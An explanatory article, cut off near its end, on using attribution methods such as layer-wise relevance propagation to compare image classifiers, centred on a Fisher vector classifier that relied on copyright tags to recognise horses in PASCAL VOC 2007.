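# Comparing trained classifiers with explanation methods to find dataset flaws, learned strategies and training problems

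## How attribution methods work and how they are used to compare models

An image classifier computes a score for each of several classes, such as "horse" or "boat", and uses the scores to assign an image to one or more of them. Its developers train it on labelled examples, then measure how often it is right on a test set of labelled images not used in training. An attribution method takes one image and one of its class scores, and gives each part of the image a number for how much it contributed to that score. These numbers can be drawn as a heatmap. Since 2015, researchers have compared the heatmaps of different classifiers and found that some relied on copyright tags, padded borders and hospital markers.

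Test accuracy does not reveal this, because it measures only how many answers are right, not what in the images produced them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. They trained systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and patient records, varying only choices that do not affect held-out performance, such as the random seed (the number that sets the random elements of training). In each field, the resulting models gave different results on tests that examined their behaviour more closely. Models trained identically except for the seed could rely on different shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the dataset but have no valid connection with the task.

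Another, older kind of failure occurs when the shortcut does raise test accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, so the most accurate model on such data has to use the ink. Well-trained models will then all tend to share the flaw, and comparing them exposes a shortcut only if at least one of them doesn't use it or relies on it less.

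Models that rely on shortcuts are usually compared to Clever Hans, a horse exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face. It got 50 of 56 answers right when it could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when it could not. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, call such models Clever Hans predictors.

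A model's strategy for a class is the set of features it relies on and how it combines them. An artefact is a trace that collection or processing leaves in the data, such as a watermark, and models can easily use artefacts as shortcuts. Strategies can also come from pre-training, in which developers train a model on a large general dataset before fine-tuning it, which means continuing the training on the task's own dataset.

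### Three models that agree on every image

Suppose an image can contain an object (o = 1) and a tag (t = 1). In the dataset, o always equals t, for example because one agency supplied every picture of the object and stamped its name on each one. Each of the three models below predicts that the object is present when its score is above zero.

| Model | Score | Object and tag | Neither | Shares of (o, t) when both are present | Object without tag | Tag without object |
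|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2o − 1 | +1 | −1 | (2, 0) | +1 | −1 |
| B | 2t − 1 | +1 | −1 | (0, 2) | −1 | +1 |
| C | o + t − 1 | +1 | −1 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The three models give the same score on every image in this dataset, so their accuracy and confidence are the same on any test set drawn from it. Their attributions differ. All three models are linear, and in a linear model each input contributes its weight times its value, as *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* explains before discussing neural networks. Model A's score comes from the object, B's from the tag, and C's from both equally. On an object without a tag, A is still right, B is wrong, and C's score is exactly on the decision boundary.

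In this example, as with real models, the result of a comparison depends on which images are used. On images with neither object nor tag, all the shares are zero for all three models, so someone who compared heatmaps only on those images would find no difference.

The other is the constant −1, which the table leaves out. It belongs to neither input, but the shares still have to add up to the score. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) spreads the constant evenly over the inputs in one of its examples of a linear classifier. Doing the same for model A gives shares of 1.5 for the object and −0.5 for the tag. The tag then appears to count against the object, although the model doesn't use the tag. An attribution therefore depends on how the method divides up the score as well as on the model.

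### What different attribution methods measure

In a deep network, each input's share of the output cannot be read directly from the weights. Several families of methods calculate these shares, and they measure different things.

Gradient sensitivity is the oldest approach. It takes the partial derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. For colour images, it usually combines the red, green and blue derivatives into one number by taking their norm, which discards the sign. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) object in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that this does not explain the classification. The derivative shows what change would make a picture more or less like a car, whereas the user wanted to know what in the picture is evidence for a car. The three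 toy models support this objection. The gradient of B is (0, 2) on every image, including the one with no tag, where the tag can hardly have contributed to the score. But because gradients describe possible changes, they separate the three models even on empty images, which is sometimes useful for comparison.

Decomposition methods share out the score itself, so that the numbers add up to it or to something close to it. A positive share speaks for the class and a negative one against. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) belongs here and gets its own treatment below. So do integrated gradients. That method starts from a baseline image $x'$, often all black, moves in a straight line to the actual image $x$, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by how far each pixel has moved:

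$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + a(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

The results add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the image's score minus the baseline's score. With "no object, no tag" as the baseline, the toy models get exactly the shares in the table, and the constant cancels because it is in both scores. However, the results depend on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets zero because it equals its baseline value, even if the model relies on that pixel being black.

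Occlusion is a more direct method, in which the analyst covers one patch of the image, runs the model again, notes how far the score falls, and repeats this for every patch. It requires no access to the inside of the model, but it is slow. *Understanding and Comparing Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification* (Lapuschkin, Müller and colleagues, 2017) describes occlusion and sampling methods as robust but computationally demanding, and uses LRP partly for that reason. Occlusion also has trouble with redundant features. Suppose a fourth toy model scores 1 if either the object or the tag is present and −1 otherwise, which agrees with A, B and C on the whole dataset. When both are present, covering either one leaves the score unchanged, so occlusion gives both features zero.

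The best-known local surrogate method is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It divides the image into segments, makes many copies with random segments blanked out, and records the classifier's score on each copy. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. They describe which segments best predict the score for images close to the original, and they vary with the segmentation and the random sample of copies.

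### Layer-wise relevance propagation, by hand

The Berlin researchers who invented LRP also used it for several of the best-known comparisons of trained classifiers, so it is worth knowing in detail. LRP starts from the score of one class, taken before the softmax (the final step that turns scores into probabilities), and passes it backwards through the network layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. The quantity that it passes back is called relevance. If $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of unit $i$ in layer $l$, the conservation rule requires that the total stay the same at every layer:

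$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_p R_p^{(1)}$$

Each unit $j$ distributes its relevance $R_j$ among the units $i$ that provide its input, in messages $R_{i\leftarrow j}$ that sum to $R_j$. A unit's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives.

Conservation, the requirement that the inputs' contributions add up to the model's score, does little by itself to determine how the score should be divided. Bach and colleagues point this out with a counterexample that divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution. The shares add up to the score, but they all have the same sign as it, so the method could never show evidence against the class in an image the model accepts. They present LRP as a set of constraints that different algorithms can satisfy with different results, so an algorithm still needs a rule for dividing each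 unit's relevance.

The simplest rule divides it in proportion to what each input contributed on the way forward. Write $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ for the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$, and $z_j$ for the sum of these contributions plus any constant (the bias). Then

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}R_j$$

An example network has two inputs, both equal to 1, two hidden units and no biases. Hidden unit H receives +4 from input 1 and −1 from input 2, for a total of 3. Hidden unit K receives −1 from input 1 and +2 from input 2, for a total of 1. Each hidden unit passes on its total if it is positive and zero otherwise, as units in most image networks do. The output is twice H plus four times K, or 6 + 4 = 10.

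The backward pass assigns a relevance of 6 to H and 4 to K. H passes 4/3 × 6 = 8 to input 1 and −1/3 × 6 = −2 to input 2. K passes −1/1 × 4 = −4 to input 1 and 2/1 × 4 = 8 to input 2. Input 1 therefore has a relevance of 8 − 4 = 4, and input 2 has −2 + 8 = 6. These add up to 10, which matches the total relevance of H and K.

K shows the weakness of this rule. Its two contributions nearly cancel, the denominator is small, and a unit with a relevance of 4 sends out messages of −4 and 8. As the denominator approaches zero, the messages can grow without limit. The epsilon rule adds a small number of matching sign to the denominator:

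$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}R_j$$

Suppose ε is 1 for the hidden units in the example and 0 for the output unit, to keep the arithmetic simple. The hidden units' denominators become 4 and 2. H now sends 6 and −1.5 to the inputs, K sends −2 and 4, and the inputs end with 4 and 2.5, for a total of 6.5. The stabiliser has absorbed the other 3.5, and a very large ε would absorb nearly all of the relevance. Biases, when a network has them, absorb or add relevance in the same way.

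The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately, so that they cannot cancel. Let $p_{ij}$ be the fraction of all the positive contributions to unit $j$ that comes from unit $i$, and $n_{ij}$ the same fraction for the negative ones. Then

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = (\alpha\,p_{ij} + \beta\,n_{ij})\,R_j, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

A common choice is α = 2 and β = −1. H then sends 12 to input 1 and −6 to input 2; K sends −4 to input 1 and 8 to input 2. The inputs end with 8 and 2. With α = 1 and β = 0, which ignores negative contributions altogether, they end with 6 and 4. (The condition α + β = 1 conserves relevance only where a unit has inputs of both signs. The output unit here has only positive ones, so it keeps the basic rule throughout.)

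Here is the same network under each method.

| Method | Input 1 | Input 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| LRP, epsilon rule, ε = 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule, α = 2, β = −1 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule, α = 1, β = 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Gradient | 4 | 6 | (not a share of the score) |
| Occlusion, input set to 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

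The network is the same in every row, but the more important input is sometimes the first and sometimes the second, and in one row neither is more important. If someone computed heatmaps for two copies of the same network, one with the basic rule and the other with the alpha-beta rule, they could mistakenly report that the copies use different strategies.

In practice, people use different rules for different layers. For their face classifiers, Lapuschkin and colleagues used the epsilon rule with ε = 0.01 in the fully connected layers near the output, and the alpha-beta rule with β = −1 in the convolutional layers below, which scan the image with small filters. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* divides the rules between layers in the same way, with ε = 1. These rules give no relevance to inputs that equal zero, such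 as the black background of an Atari game, because zero times any weight is zero. For their game-playing networks, Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore used a different rule in the lowest layer, which distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights alone.

### The steps of a comparative audit

A comparative audit explains several models on the same inputs with the same method, and then tests the differences that turn up.

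A comparison starts with the choice of images and class score. Both models' heatmaps have to explain the score for the same class, even on an image where one model predicts another class, because heatmaps for "horse" and "car" would differ even within a single model. Some of the images should contain whatever the models might be using, as the empty images in the toy example showed.

It can be hard to apply the same attribution method to very different models. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that condenses statistics of many small image patches into one long vector. They had to extend LRP to cover the older design and chose the epsilon rule with ε = 100 for its heatmaps, whereas for the deep network they also computed the alpha-beta rule. (They write that rule with a minus sign in front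 of β, so their α = 2, β = 1 is the same setting as α = 2, β = −1 above.) When models differ this much, part of any difference between heatmaps may come from the rules, which leaves more to check in the later steps of the audit.

Even among neural networks, heatmaps may differ for reasons unrelated to what the models have learned. The four architectures in the face study had filters from 2 to 11 pixels wide in their lowest layers, and this difference alone makes heatmaps finer or coarser. To bring the four to a comparable grain, Lapuschkin and colleagues spread the relevance evenly over the inputs of each unit in some of the lower layers. Software also often divides each heatmap by its own largest value before colouring it, which Bach and colleagues warn can make weak evidence look prominent. They found that dividing by the largest value over a whole set of images can give a truer picture,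 since it keeps the relative sizes. Scores from different models may be on different scales, so it is safer to compare the fraction of relevance that falls in each part of the image.

One pair of heatmaps is an anecdote, so the next step is to aggregate. The simplest way is to average the heatmaps of all the images in a class. This works well for a feature that keeps its place, such as a tag in the bottom left corner, and badly for one that wanders. Because relevances add up, the analyst can also sum them over any region of interest. Where the dataset comes with boxes drawn around the objects, Bach and colleagues divide the average relevance per pixel outside the box by the average inside:

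$$\mu = \frac{\frac{1}{|P_{out}|}\sum_{q\in P_{out}}R_q}{\frac{1}{|P_{in}|}\sum_{p\in P_{in}}R_p}$$

A high μ means that the model uses the surroundings. The measure is admittedly rough, because the box around a climbing aeroplane is mostly sky. Averages also cannot distinguish a model that half-relies on the tag in every image from one that relies on it fully in half of them. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) addresses this problem by clustering the heatmaps of many images to find the distinct strategies within a class.

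The aggregate should be used to form a testable hypothesis. A heatmap marks a place in the image but doesn't identify which property of that place the score depends on. A hot bottom left corner might mean the tag, the grass or the texture of the ground. One testable hypothesis is that model B's score for this class depends on the tag and model A's does not. If so, removing the tag should change model B's score but not model A's.

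Once an attribution method has highlighted a feature, the next step is an intervention, a deliberate change to the input to see whether the output changes. D'Amour and colleagues class such tests as contrastive evaluations because they compare each image with altered versions of itself, so other differences between images don't affect the result. Interventions are best done in both directions, by deleting the feature where it occurs and by pasting it into images of another class, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with a copyright tag on horse pictures. The edit itself may disturb the model, since a smudged corner is unlike anything in the training data. Making an equal smudge elsewhere in the image helps check for this. The second model in the comparison is also a partial control. If its score barely changes, the edit probably hasn't spoiled the image as a whole.

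The last step is to test both models on data without the suspected feature. Interventions on a handful of images show that the tag can change the score, but not how many mistakes it will cause. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that features that predicted the label in training may become irrelevant or misleading on data from a different distribution, and that the ordinary training objective does not determine how a model will perform there. That performance therefore has to be measured. If the dataset already contains enough untagged images, it is enough to report accuracy separately for tagged and untagged ones. Otherwise, someone has to collect new images or edit the old ones in bulk. The toy dataset has no images where o and t differ, so only new images can reveal that B fails.

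The findings about random seeds suggest a further precaution, which is to train each architecture several times with different seeds. This takes more computation, but it would show how much heatmaps can differ by chance alone. A difference between the heatmaps of two architectures may not come from the architecture, since the heatmaps of two copies of the same architecture may differ just as much.

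### Checking the heatmap by damaging the image

All this assumes that the heatmap accurately shows what the model relies on. A heatmap can look convincing and still mislead, and a person may find it plausible only because it matches how they would look at the image themselves. A test that doesn't depend on human judgement is to destroy parts of the image, starting with the most relevant, and measure how fast the model's score falls. If the heatmap ranks the parts correctly, the score should fall faster than when they are destroyed in another order.

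The procedure divides the image into regions and sorts them by relevance, highest first. It replaces the top region with random noise, records the score, replaces the next region as well, and carries on down the list. Since one draw of noise might happen to help or harm, the procedure repeats the replacement several times and averages. If $x^{(i)}$ is the image after $i$ replacements out of a total of $I$, Bach and colleagues sum up the result as the average fall in the score:

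$$A = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\left(f(x) - f(x^{(i)})\right)$$

A larger A means a better ranking. Model B from the toy example has attributions (0, 2), which rank the tag first. If we use removal instead of noise, removing the tag lowers the score from +1 to −1, a fall of 2. Removing the object as well changes nothing further, so A = (2 + 2)/2 = 2. A heatmap that wrongly ranked the object first would give total falls of 0 and then 2, so A = 1. For model C, the total falls are 1 and then 2 in either order, so both rankings get the same A, as they should, because C uses both features equally.

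Bach and colleagues introduced an early version of this test on handwritten digits, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so inverting a pixel is enough to destroy it. In images of threes and fours, the score of the correct digit fell sharply when they inverted the most relevant pixels first, but very slowly when they started with the pixels whose relevance was closest to zero. Some of the most relevant pixels were blank. The gap on the left side of a 3 is evidence that it is not an 8, and filling in the highly relevant blank pixels made the network classify threes as eights. The relevance of blank pixels is a good reason not to grade heatmaps by how neatly they cover the object.

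Samek and colleagues extended the check from single pixels to regions of colour photographs and ran it on three large image collections. LRP did better than gradient sensitivity and deconvolution, another method that sends a signal backwards through the network but discards negative evidence. The same group had also developed LRP. When Bach and colleagues applied the check to the Fisher vector classifier, the LRP rankings beat random ones. The best heatmaps came from the epsilon rule with ε = 100, a setting that violates conservation, so an exact sum appears to be neither necessary nor sufficient for a good ranking.

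The check depends on what replaces the removed regions. Bach and colleagues point out that a grey box will mask a flower but not a grey road. Noise would mask both, but a photograph with patches of noise is unlike anything in the model's training data, and its score may fall for that reason alone. Comparing against a random order of removal helps, since the random order adds just as much noise. A comparative audit has to run the check on each model separately, because a rule that ranks regions well in one network may rank them poorly in the other, making one heatmap less trustworthy.

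## Two image classifiers that recognised horses equally well for different reasons

For years, researchers tested image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. Each photograph has labels for whichever of 20 classes appear in it, such as horse, boat or sheep, and a box around each labelled object. Bach and colleagues used the set to compare a Fisher vector classifier with a fine-tuned neural network, and Lapuschkin and colleagues extended the comparison in 2019. (Sebastian Bach and Sebastian Lapuschkin are the same person.) The two classifiers were almost equally good at recognising horses, but on some horse pictures the Fisher vector classifier relied on a copyright tag in the corner.

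Both papers measure performance by average precision. Calculating it for horses starts with sorting the test images by their horse score, highest first. Each image that contains a horse then gets a fraction, which is the share of images from the top of the list down to and including that image that contain horses. Average precision is essentially the average of these fractions. It reaches 100% if every image with a horse ranks above every image without one.

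| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% | 1.15 |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% | 6.32 |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% | 24.46 |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99% | 72.12% | 12.13 |

Lapuschkin and colleagues describe the difference for horses as not statistically significant. Based on these figures, someone who only needed a horse detector would have had no reason to prefer either model.

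### How the two classifiers work

To turn an image into one long vector, the Fisher vector classifier first shrinks the image to at most 480 pixels a side and converts it to greyscale. It then computes a SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) descriptor for each overlapping patch, of which there are about 69,000 in the average image. Each descriptor is 128 numbers that describe how strongly, and in which directions, the brightness changes within the patch. A standard compression step then shortens each descriptor to 80 numbers.

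Next, the classifier compares the descriptors with a vocabulary of typical patches. The vocabulary is a Gaussian mixture model, here a set of 256 bell-shaped clusters fitted to descriptors from the training images. Cluster $k$ has a mean $\mu_k$, a spread $\sigma_k$ and a weight $\pi_k$, which is the fraction of descriptors it accounts for. If $\gamma_k(l)$ is the degree, from 0 to 1, to which descriptor $l$ belongs to cluster $k$, then the descriptor contributes

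$$\Psi_{\mu_k}(l)=\frac{\gamma_k(l)}{\sqrt{\pi_k}}\cdot\frac{l-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}, \qquad \Psi_{\sigma_k}(l)=\frac{\gamma_k(l)}{\sqrt{\pi_k}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(\frac{(l-\mu_k)^2}{\sigma_k^2}-1\right)$$

$\Psi_{\mu_k}$ measures how far the descriptor is above or below the cluster's mean, and $\Psi_{\sigma_k}$ measures whether it is further from the mean than is usual for that cluster. Suppose that, for one of the 80 numbers, a cluster has mean 5, spread 2 and weight 0.25. A descriptor that belongs entirely to this cluster contributes 1/√0.25 × (8 − 5)/2 = 3 to $\Psi_{\mu_k}$ if its value is 8, and −3 if its value is 2. The classifier averages these contributions over the whole image, so the two cancel.

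Each cluster also has one number for how common it is in the image, so it provides 1 + 2 × 80 = 161 numbers, and all 256 clusters provide 41,216. The classifier does this separately for eight areas (the whole image, three strips and four quarters), so the full Fisher vector has about 330,000 entries. It takes the signed square root of each entry and rescales the vector to length 1. Twenty linear classifiers, one for each class, then multiply the entries by learned weights and add the results. Each predicts that its class is present if the total is above zero.

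The neural network started as a standard model trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection with 1,000 classes. Bach and colleagues gave it 20 outputs, one for each PASCAL class, and fine-tuned it on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC. They scaled each picture to 256 pixels on its longer side and padded it to a square by repeating the border pixels. They then cut five crops of 227 by 227 pixels from each square, one from each corner and one from the centre. Including mirror images, this produced 115,300 training crops.

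They also tried to give both models the same opportunity to use an object's surroundings. Developers often train networks on crops from around the object boxes, but neither model used the boxes in training. The researchers tested the network on only the central crop of each image, which they also used for its heatmaps. Enlarging the test images and averaging over 12 to 35 crops would have raised its mean average precision from 72.12% to 75.9%.

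### Passing relevance back through a Fisher vector

LRP already existed for neural networks and simpler patch-based classifiers, but the patch-based version assumed that contributions are mostly non-negative. Fisher vector contributions can be positive or negative, as the example with 3 and −3 shows, so Bach and colleagues had to adapt the method.

Their version starts at the final linear classifier, where the shares are easy to calculate. Entry $d$ of the normalised vector, $\phi_d$, gets its weight times its value, plus an equal share of the constant $b$ among the $D$ entries:

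$$R_d = w_d\,\phi_d + \frac{b}{D}$$

Each entry then distributes its relevance among the patches. If $m_d(l)$ is what patch $l$ contributed to entry $d$, the relevance of the patch is

$$R_l = \sum_d R_d\,\frac{m_d(l)}{\sum_{l'} m_d(l') + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\sum_{l'} m_d(l')\big)}$$

Here the stabiliser ε suppresses entries whose contributions cancel. With Bach and colleagues' setting of ε = 100, an entry whose contributions add up to 900 passes on 900/1000, or 90%, of its relevance, while one whose contributions add up to 1 passes on 1/101, or about 1%.

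The last step divides each patch's relevance evenly among its pixels, then sums each pixel's shares from all the patches that cover it. This makes the heatmaps coarse. A thin line in the photograph can only appear as a band about as wide as a patch, whereas the network's heatmaps can follow the line closely.

Bach and colleagues also had to adapt the perturbation check, which destroys the most relevant parts of an image first. Random pixels would create false edges, which SIFT descriptors respond to, and a blurred region could resemble sky or water. The researchers therefore replaced the descriptors instead of the pixels, using plausible ones drawn from the mixture model.

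### Sheep, boats and horses

The network recognised sheep much better than the Fisher vector classifier did. In the heatmaps for two example pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's positive relevance is on the wool and the grass, and a human face has negative relevance. The network's relevance is mostly along the sheep's outline. Bach and colleagues conclude that the network does so much better mainly because it can model the exact shape of a sheep.

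Two pictures are limited evidence for this conclusion. Since the Fisher vector heatmaps can't show thin lines, they would look blurred even if that classifier did use the outline. The paper also describes no intervention for sheep. An obvious one would be to change the wool but keep the outline, or the reverse, and see which model's score fell.

The evidence is better for boats. The Fisher vector classifier's relevance is mostly on the water below the boat, and the network's is on the boat. Heatmaps averaged over a sample of landscape-format boat pictures show the same pattern, with the Fisher vector classifier's relevance along the bottom and the network's around the middle. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that boats could even count against the class "boat" in the Fisher vector classifier. Hulls and sails that blocked the water or the horizon often had negative relevance. So did a person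 standing in front of the water, although people appear in almost a third of the boat pictures.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also gave both models a picture of a shipwreck on land. The network still used the wreck's outline as evidence for a boat. The Fisher vector classifier found strong evidence against a boat and predicted an aeroplane. Bach and colleagues had expected this classifier to perform much worse on boats out of the water. The shipwreck result fits that expectation, but measuring the drop in performance would require a whole set of such pictures.

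The Fisher vector classifier similarly used open sky in the top half of the image to recognise aeroplanes. Trees that blocked the sky counted against the class, and sometimes parts of the aeroplane did too. Using water or sky can be reasonable, since boats are usually on water, but it becomes a mistake when the classifier has to work on pictures where the usual background is missing or appears without the object.

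In the horse picture that Bach and colleagues show, the network's relevance is on the horse and rider, but almost all of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance is in the bottom left corner. When they looked closely at that corner, they found a small copyright tag, which is not part of the scene. Lapuschkin and colleagues later found similar tags at the bottom or bottom left of about 20% of the horse pictures, in both the training and the test images. The tagged pictures came from one horse-themed online collection. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) adds that the PASCAL VOC images were gathered automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr, which may be how so many pictures from one source got into a single class.

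The tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade in a widely used benchmark. People who check such a dataset look at whether the horse images contain horses, and these did. The test set had the same tags, so it couldn't expose the problem either.

The classifier must also have had ways to recognise horses without the tag. A detector that used only the tag would rank the tagged fifth of the horse pictures first and the rest at random, and its average precision would be far below 80.45%. Many of the untagged horse pictures are from show-jumping events, and Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the classifier used the hurdles too.

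### Removing the tag and pasting it onto a car

Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from horse pictures and ran both models again. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse in the examples they show, and the relevance in the corner disappeared. The network's score and heatmap hardly changed, so the edit probably hadn't spoiled the picture as a whole.

They also tried the reverse, using a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier correctly found no horse in the original picture, but detected one after they pasted in the tag. This is the most convincing result in the comparison, because the tag changed the decision on a picture with no horse, rider or hurdle.

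The test has two limits. Horses often stand on grass, so the meadow may already have brought the picture close to being classified as a horse, and the same tag on a car in a city street might not have been enough. The classifier also consists of 20 separate detectors that don't compete, and the detailed account of the test covers only the horse detector. The car detector may well have still detected a car, even though the main text describes the prediction as changing from "car" to "horse".

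To see how much the tag mattered across the dataset, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared each model's recall, the fraction of horse pictures it detects, on the test set's horse pictures with and without a tag. The Fisher vector classifier had considerably higher recall on the tagged pictures, while the network's recall was about the same on both. The tagged pictures share a source, so they may differ from the others in more than the tag. But if they were easier pictures of horses, the network's recall should have been higher on them too.

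### Measuring how much relevance is outside the object

To compare all 20 classes, Bach and colleagues used the outside-inside relevance ratio, μ, which is the average relevance per pixel outside the object's box divided by the average inside it. The 2019 paper's formula is almost the same but counts only pixels with positive relevance, which can change the result greatly.

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels. The box around the horse covers 2,000 of them and has a total relevance of 10, and every pixel in it is positive. The other 8,000 pixels have a total relevance of 8, all of it on a tag that covers 100 pixels. The original definition divides the 8 by all 8,000 outside pixels, and the 2019 definition divides it by only the 100 positive ones:

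$$\mu_{\text{original}} = \frac{8/8000}{10/2000} = 0.2, \qquad \mu_{2019} = \frac{8/100}{10/2000} = 16$$

This looks like a model that concentrates on the horse under the original definition, and like one that hardly uses the horse under the 2019 definition. Neither description fits well, because 44% of the heatmap's relevance is on a tag.

A simpler measure is the fraction of positive relevance that is on the object. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) calls this relevance mass accuracy and uses the object's exact outline instead of a box. The table below shows all three measures for the same 10,000-pixel image, using the box for each.

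| Relevance outside the box | Relevance inside the box | Original ratio | 2019 ratio | Positive relevance inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +8 on the tag | +10, spread evenly | 0.2 | 16 | 56% |
| +8, spread evenly | +10, spread evenly | 0.2 | 0.2 | 56% |
| +8 on the tag, −8 over the rest | +10, spread evenly | 0 | 16 | 56% |
| +8, spread evenly | +2 on half the pixels, −1.9 on the other half | 20 | 0.5 | 20% |

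The original ratio is the same for a small tag as for faint use of the whole background, and enough negative relevance elsewhere cancels the tag's contribution completely. In the last row, the positive and negative relevance inside the box nearly cancel, so the original ratio becomes very large. This row resembles the Fisher vector classifier's boats, which had negative relevance where they blocked the water. The 2019 ratio avoids this cancellation, but it depends heavily on how concentrated the relevance is.

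The bar heights in the two papers' charts can't be compared with each other if each chart follows its paper's printed formula. It is unclear whether the first chart does, because Bach and colleagues introduce the ratio as a measure of positive relevance and then define it over all pixels.

Both papers report generally higher ratios for the Fisher vector classifier than for the network. In the first, Bach and colleagues name boats and aeroplanes as the classes where the Fisher vector classifier used the surroundings most, followed by indoor classes such as chairs, dining tables, potted plants and sofas. They don't mention horses there, although the horse class has the most blatant shortcut in the dataset. The worked example suggests this is because a tag is so small that even strong relevance on it adds very little to the average over all the pixels outside the box.

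Averaging over a class makes the ratios even harder to interpret. If one horse picture in five had a ratio of 16 and the others 0.2, the class average would be 3.36, which describes none of the pictures. The Fisher vector heatmaps are also coarser than the network's, which affects how many pixels count as positive. Comparing classes within one model is therefore safer than comparing the two models.

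The papers also connect the ratio with performance. Bach and colleagues list seven classes where the network used the surroundings least, and describe its lead in each as significant. Cars and aeroplanes don't fit this description very well, because the network's leads there were 5.34 and 9.00 points, both below its average of 12.13. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues conjectured that models perform better on classes where they rely on the object itself. For the Fisher vector classifier, they drew one trend line through all 20 classes and another without boats and aeroplanes, which they treated as outliers. But the classifier did well on those two classes by using the background, so they are the best evidence against the conjecture.

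### What could have caused the difference

The two papers give different reasons why the models learned different strategies. In the first, Bach and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to architecture. They argue that the Fisher vector classifier makes up for its lack of depth by using an object's surroundings, and that the network is accurate enough not to need them. They add that learning many classes together favours features of natural objects over low-level ones such as the text of a tag.

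By 2019 the emphasis had moved to the data and the pre-training. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that the Fisher vector classifier learned from a small dataset with little variety, whereas the network had already learned from ImageNet. ImageNet has no class called "horse", but it has "zebra" and "sorrel" (a reddish-brown horse), so the network started with features that respond to horses and only had to adapt its outputs. They also blame the eight image areas. Each area has its own entries in the Fisher vector, so the classifier can easily learn that a certain pattern in the bottom left means a horse.

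Each of these reasons is plausible, but the comparison can't separate them, because the models differed in nearly everything that might matter.

| | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Fixed patch descriptors | Learned in every layer |
| Pre-training | None | ImageNet |
| PASCAL training images | 2007 edition | 2012 edition |
| Size of image | Up to 480 pixels on the longer side | 256 pixels on the longer side |
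| Colour | No | Yes |
| Part of image used in testing | All of it | Central crop |
| LRP rules | Epsilon rule, then an even spread over each patch | Alpha-beta rule in the 2019 heatmaps |

The difference in training images may matter most for the horse result. Lapuschkin and colleagues counted the tags in the 2007 pictures, which the Fisher vector classifier learned from. The network was fine-tuned on the 2012 edition. If few of the horse pictures in that edition have tags, the network had little opportunity to learn the shortcut, and the fact that it doesn't rely on the tag is not evidence about the effect of its depth or pre-training.

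The small print of a tag may also have been too blurred for the network to use, because its version of each picture was about half as wide and half as high as the Fisher vector classifier's. The central crop also removed nearly 6% of the padded square on each side. This cuts a strip off the bottom of a portrait photograph and off the left of a landscape one. The crop may therefore have removed some tags in testing, although the corner crops would have included them in training. If a tag had already been cropped out, editing it out of the photograph could not change the network's score.

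The difference in LRP rules matters less for horses than for sheep. Removing a tag and measuring the score doesn't involve LRP, so the results of those interventions would hold even if the heatmaps were poor. For sheep, the heatmaps are the only evidence, and it's hard to know how much of the contrast between wool and outline comes from the rules.

Separating the causes would require models that differ in one respect at a time. One could fine-tune the same network on the 2007 images, train another copy on them without ImageNet pre-training, and give the Fisher vector classifier smaller pictures. If only the copy without pre-training used the tag, that would support the 2019 explanation.

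### A deep network that did use the tag

In *How Much Can I Trust You?*, Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020) later filled part of this gap. They trained VGG16, a deep network with 16 layers of learned weights, on the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC. They mainly wanted to measure the uncertainty of a heatmap, and used the horse tag as a test case.

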